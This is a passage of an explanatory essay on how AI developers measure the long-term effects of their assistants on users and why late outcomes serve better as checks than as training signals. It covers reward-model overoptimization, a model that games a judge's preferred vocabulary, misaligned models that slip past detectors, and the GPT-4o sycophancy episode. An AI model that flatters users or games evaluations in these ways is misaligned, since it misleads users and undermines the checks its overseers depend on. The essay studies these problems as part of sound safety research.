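This is a weak reason to doubt that following an assistant's advice generally makes people happier. A single conversation is a small intervention, and general wellbeing may be too broad a measure. Someone who follows advice to ask for a pay rise may get one without scoring higher on a wellbeing questionnaire three weeks later. A question about the person's own goal, as in the running example, would be more likely to detect the benefit.

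People were about as willing to follow advice on serious decisions as on trivial ones, so even occasional bad advice could matter. During the trial, a second model screened every reply, and the software replaced any reply that model flagged as harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people, or about one in 100, would have seen at least one of these replies.

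### Harms that affect one person in a thousand

No participant in that trial reported seeing harmful or distressing content. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance of finding no cases among n people is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. Finding no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n. For 2,302 people, that limit is 1.3 in 1,000, so the harm could still affect up to 1,300 of every million users.

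Average scores are almost useless for detecting harms this rare. Suppose one in ten people who see a harmful reply suffers lasting harm, such as an illness after stopping a prescribed medicine. About one user in 1,000 would be harmed. If a new version doubles that rate and each additional person harmed loses 50 points on the goal scale, the average falls by only 0.05 points, or 0.002 SD. Detecting that drop would take about three million answers per group.

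It is much more efficient to count the cases. If the harm affects a share p₁ of the holdout group and p₂ of users of the released version, the number of people needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The table gives the result for a harm that doubles, with the usual two-sided threshold and with a one-sided threshold of 1.645.

| Rate of harm | Answers per group, two-sided | Answers per group, one-sided |
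|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,320 | 1,820 |
| Rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 18,500 |
| Rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 185,000 |

With 23,500 answers per group, the company would expect about 24 cases in the holdout group and 47 among users of the released version. Even these counts are optimistic if the company finds cases through a survey, because people who have been seriously harmed may be the least likely to answer.

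For rare and severe harms, it is therefore better to start by reading the replies. Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial far too small to detect a rise in the number of people harmed, but by screening replies they found 22 people who would have seen potentially harmful advice. Screening works only if the danger is visible in individual replies, however. A sycophantic reply may seem kind and reasonable by itself, and the damage may come from getting dozens like it. Holdouts and trials are more useful for harms like this, which are small for each person but common enough to change an average.

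### Using the measurements to change the assistant

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that measuring long-term effects after the fact is not enough, and that developers should also track how users are changing while conversations are still going on. They want developers to use these measurements to train the next model, and suggest changing an assistant's instructions as soon as a user's messages show that a risk is growing.

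Their argument has merit because an audit finds harm only after it has happened. If a user becomes more isolated in the first month, a holdout result in the third comes too late to prevent it. Holdouts also measure averages, which can hide harm to one group of users if others improve.

They recommend combining three kinds of evidence, because each has different weaknesses. Trials use random assignment to show what the assistant caused, but most last only weeks, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use are more natural but can't establish cause, and companies own most of them. Researchers can use simulated users to study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but long simulations tend to become unrealistic and can't reveal a risk that is absent from the simulator's training data.

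Developers can't observe loneliness or dependence directly during a conversation. They would need a model to estimate these from what users write, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be poor. For example, someone who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed. A score computed from today's messages is another fast signal, so developers would have to validate it against questionnaires or other records of how users are doing months later. That validation requires the same long trials and holdouts as an audit.

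Developers can act on an audit without such a score. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, all three assistants used the same underlying model and differed mainly in how they responded to users' opinions. A developer that finds the result convincing can instruct its assistant to stop affirming everything users say, without working out which of 12 conversations made someone less satisfied with their friends. It can then test the change in another trial to see whether satisfaction recovers.

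## Whether a signal kept for checking stays trustworthy

A check is useful only while a good result still means that users are doing well. If a company trains its assistant to raise the same score that it uses for checks, a high score could mean that the assistant helps people or just that it has become good at raising the score. This is the main argument for keeping late outcomes out of training:

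1. A measure is weaker evidence about a model that training has shaped to score well on it.
2. Checking a model with a measure shapes the model less than training on that measure does.
3. A developer needs some measure that training has not shaped.
4. So developers should keep late outcomes for checks.

Schools keep exam papers secret for a similar reason. But all three premises have exceptions, and the conclusion also assumes that a late outcome is a good measure to keep for checking.

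### How training wears out a measure

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized an assistant against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the assistant's replies.

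The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n replies to each prompt and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward used to train the model. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the optimized assistant replies just as the original did, and it grows as the replies become less typical of the original. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

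best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

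Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A developer who saw only the proxy score could not tell where the gold score peaked. This is good evidence that developers need a measure they have not trained on. But the proxy stayed informative early in optimization, since a higher proxy score went with a higher gold score up to the peak. A little training on late outcomes would probably leave them informative too.

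Gao and colleagues prove that if a proxy's only fault is random noise that follows a bell curve, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score because of the winner's curse, but never falls. If the gold score does fall, the proxy probably has a systematic error. For example, it may have learned from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when replies are already far too long.

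A 90-day survey is both noisy and open to systematic error. The noise only slows improvement, but if an assistant talks users into overstating their progress, the survey results will be too high, and strong optimization could then leave users worse off.

A survey that 60% of users answer is in some respects a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy for how well people's lives have gone. If the company could observe that, a defender of direct rewards could correctly argue that a late outcome resembles the gold score more than a proxy, so training on it can't go far wrong.

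### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tested how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach.

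In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the average gain can be no more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. The limit is the smaller of the two terms. Once K exceeds what the data can support, further optimization can't raise the limit and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

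More data helps little. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by less than 40%. The experiments showed similar diminishing returns, though for the smallest proxy a curve based on ln M (R² = 0.990) fitted almost as well as the predicted √(ln M) (R² = 0.992).

The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. Late outcomes would be much noisier. In the running example, 48.6% of comparisons between users of the two versions would favor the wrong version. A company measuring one difference can overcome this by averaging over thousands of people, but a reward model has to learn a great many differences from the same data.

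Retraining the reward model on fresh data also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions that they did not test, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Under the formula, retraining weekly for a year would add nearly three times as much as retraining every 90 days (ln 52 = 3.95 against ln 4 = 1.39). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

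### Twelve bits a year

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of eight versions passes on at most three bits, because three such questions are enough to identify the winner. A company that makes this choice four times a year passes on at most 12 bits a year about its users.

Training on the same users' scores could pass on far more information. With 1,000 answers per version, the company collects 32,000 answers a year. Each is a whole number from 0 to 100 and can hold up to 6.7 bits, so the total is at most about 213,000 bits. Much of this would be noise, which training can also fit.

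The company can easily let more than 12 bits through. If its designers see the full ranking of all eight versions, they get up to 15.3 bits per round, or 61 a year. If they read users' comments and build the next versions to address them, they get much more.

The limit on information provides some protection. Suppose one candidate version in a million has an unusual habit that makes users exaggerate their progress. Even if such a version always wins, picking the best of eight raises the chance of releasing one to only eight in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can strengthen a slight tendency step by step until it becomes a habit that none of the original candidates had.

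But the number of bits doesn't limit the harm, because the candidates may already be extreme. Suppose that one in 20 candidates is flattering enough to win any comparison based on the survey. With eight candidates per round, such a candidate has a 34% chance of winning each round and an 81% chance of winning at least one of four. If the company has trained all eight on thumbs-up ratings, they may all be flattering, in which case it will release a flattering one even if it uses no information from the late outcomes.

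*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model judged another's explanations of defects. Automated edits to the second model's prompt led it to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the model more precise at identifying defects.

Choosing by a signal is also not always gentler than training on it. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy score, the gold scores were fairly similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. In the example above, best-of-60,000 selection did harm even though nobody changed the model. So the main reason a late outcome shapes the assistant less as a check than as a training signal is that the company checks so rarely.

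### Throwing a model away and patching it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a stronger claim for checks. It concerns misaligned AI systems, which don't pursue what their developers intended. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a slight change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

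If the developer trains a model to pass the test, the model will probably stay misaligned and become harder to detect, so the chance that it is aligned remains about 10%. The developer could instead test each model only after training, discard those that fail and start again with another method. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones would pass, and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes would therefore have a 50% chance of being aligned, however many others the developer discarded first.

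This advantage depends on discarding the models that fail. Each test takes 90 days and only 18% of the models pass, so testing one at a time would take an average of 500 days to find one that passes.

A company whose assistant fails an audit is likely to patch it and test it again. Suppose each patch leaves the harm in place but gives the assistant an independent 10% chance of passing. After ten attempts, it has a 65% chance of having passed at least once. Used this way, the audit becomes a slow form of training, and a pass is weak evidence that the harm is gone. An auditor who knows how many attempts there were can allow for this, so companies should report the failures as well as the pass.

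The post has other limits, and its author and commenters point out several of them. Developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, which makes testing more like training. Their methods may also share a flaw, and if none of them works, discarding models until one passes only finds a misaligned model that the test can't detect. And if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

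The 50% figure also applies to a fixed pass mark. If the company keeps looking for higher scores, it may end up with models that score high because of the test's faults, as happened with best-of-n.

### Repeated tests as optimization

Some critics argue, correctly, that regular A/B testing also optimizes an assistant. If a company keeps every change that raises retention and drops the rest, the assistant will evolve towards whatever brings people back, even if nobody puts retention into the reward. This matters more for companies that test often. Ten keep-or-drop decisions a week pass on up to 520 bits of information a year, compared with 12 for the quarterly choice among eight versions.

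Late outcomes are useful for checking partly because they are slow. A company can't repeat a 90-day test often enough to shape the assistant as quickly as it could with a faster test. But the effects of choosing releases by the results still add up over the years, and after 20 or 30 such choices the company should trust the measure less. It could guard against this by recording another late outcome that it never uses to decide on a release.

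### Using the same answers twice

Because each batch of late outcomes takes 90 days to collect, a company will want to use it more than once. For instance, it could store 9,000 conversations with their 90-day scores and test every new reward model on them. But if its researchers keep adjusting the reward model after seeing the results, they will gradually fit it to chance events in the lives of those 9,000 people.

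Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated what can go wrong when researchers use a holdout set, the data kept back for testing, to help choose the rule they are testing. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random features each and labelled every record at random, so no rule could truly predict the labels better than a coin toss. They used half the records for training and the other half as the holdout set. They selected features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined 500 of them into one rule. On the holdout set, the rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

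They also prove that if all the feedback from earlier tests fits into k bits, the chance that the next test is misleading rises at most 2ᵏ-fold. Suppose the company accepts a reward model if its scores have a correlation above 0.05 with the 9,000 late outcomes. A worthless reward model has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck. After 12 pass-or-fail results, that chance is at most 4,096 in a million, or 0.4%. After 20, the multiplier is more than a million, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. Maintaining the same guarantee requires roughly 550 more stored conversations for each further result.

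Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout so that researchers could check more results against a holdout set before it became unreliable. Researchers give the program a result from their training data, and it compares this with the result from the holdout set. If the two are close, the program only confirms that. If not, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%, although the settings were less strict than the proof requires.

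Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of permitted uses of a holdout set grows roughly with the square of its size. With ordinary reuse, the number grows only in proportion to the size, according to *The Generic Holdout*. In both cases, researchers can choose each new test after seeing the earlier results.

These methods ensure that a result for the stored users also holds for other people like them, but they can't correct a biased survey. If flattery makes people overstate their progress, both stored and new users will overstate it.

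### What a company gives up

A company that never trains on late outcomes wastes some of the information they contain about what helps people. In the example with eight versions and 1,000 answers per version, though, the eight averages contain only about 3.7 bits about the versions' true effects (8 × ½ log₂ 1.9), and picking the version with the best average already brings most of the possible gain. The individual answers also contain information about which replies helped, but only a company with millions of users willing to answer could extract much of it.

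*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about misalignment detectors, argues that developers have many imperfect measures, some better for training and others better kept for checking. A company could therefore train on some late outcomes and keep others for checking.

If a developer trains on half of its users' survey answers and keeps the other half for checks, it avoids being misled by chance. But both halves come from the same survey, so an assistant that learns to influence the answers will look good in both. It would be safer to train on one outcome, such as reported progress, and reserve a different one for checks, such as a timed swim or users' satisfaction with their friendships.

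### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a check can fail because it has the same bias as the reward. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

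OpenAI's checks did not stop the new model's release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the model had just been trained to improve. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

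The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the new version, known internally as HH, won its A/B tests because people came back to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they weren't an independent check because flattery can raise both.

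A second check is more useful when its errors are independent of the first's. In the misalignment test example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second, equally accurate test raises that chance to 90% if the two tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 50% if the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first. The testers had only an impression, but its errors were probably of a different kind from those in the users' ratings, so it deserved more weight than another thousand ratings would have.

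A check can be useful even if it contains errors. Wahi notes that an error of the same size for every option does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. If the 90-day survey makes every version look five points better than it is, the company will still choose the right one. An error is dangerous when it grows with the behavior that training encourages. For example, the error in users' ratings grows as an assistant becomes more flattering.

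The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a 90-day survey with questions only about the assistant might also have missed the problem. A question about users' friendships might have worked better, but the result would have arrived in late July, about three months after OpenAI noticed the problem itself.

### What OpenAI has said since

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later, it said it would also change its checks by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers, and treating problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, OpenAI later cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5.

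OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

These statements leave open whether OpenAI uses long-term satisfaction and return visits as rewards or as checks. The promise to weight satisfaction heavily could mean that it makes up more of the reward or that it counts for more in release decisions. Training on return visits would make a rise in them weaker evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Even when used only as a check, return visits can favour flattery, as they reportedly did in April. OpenAI also says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do. That would be a better check if OpenAI measured it by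 something other than the user's opinion of the conversation.
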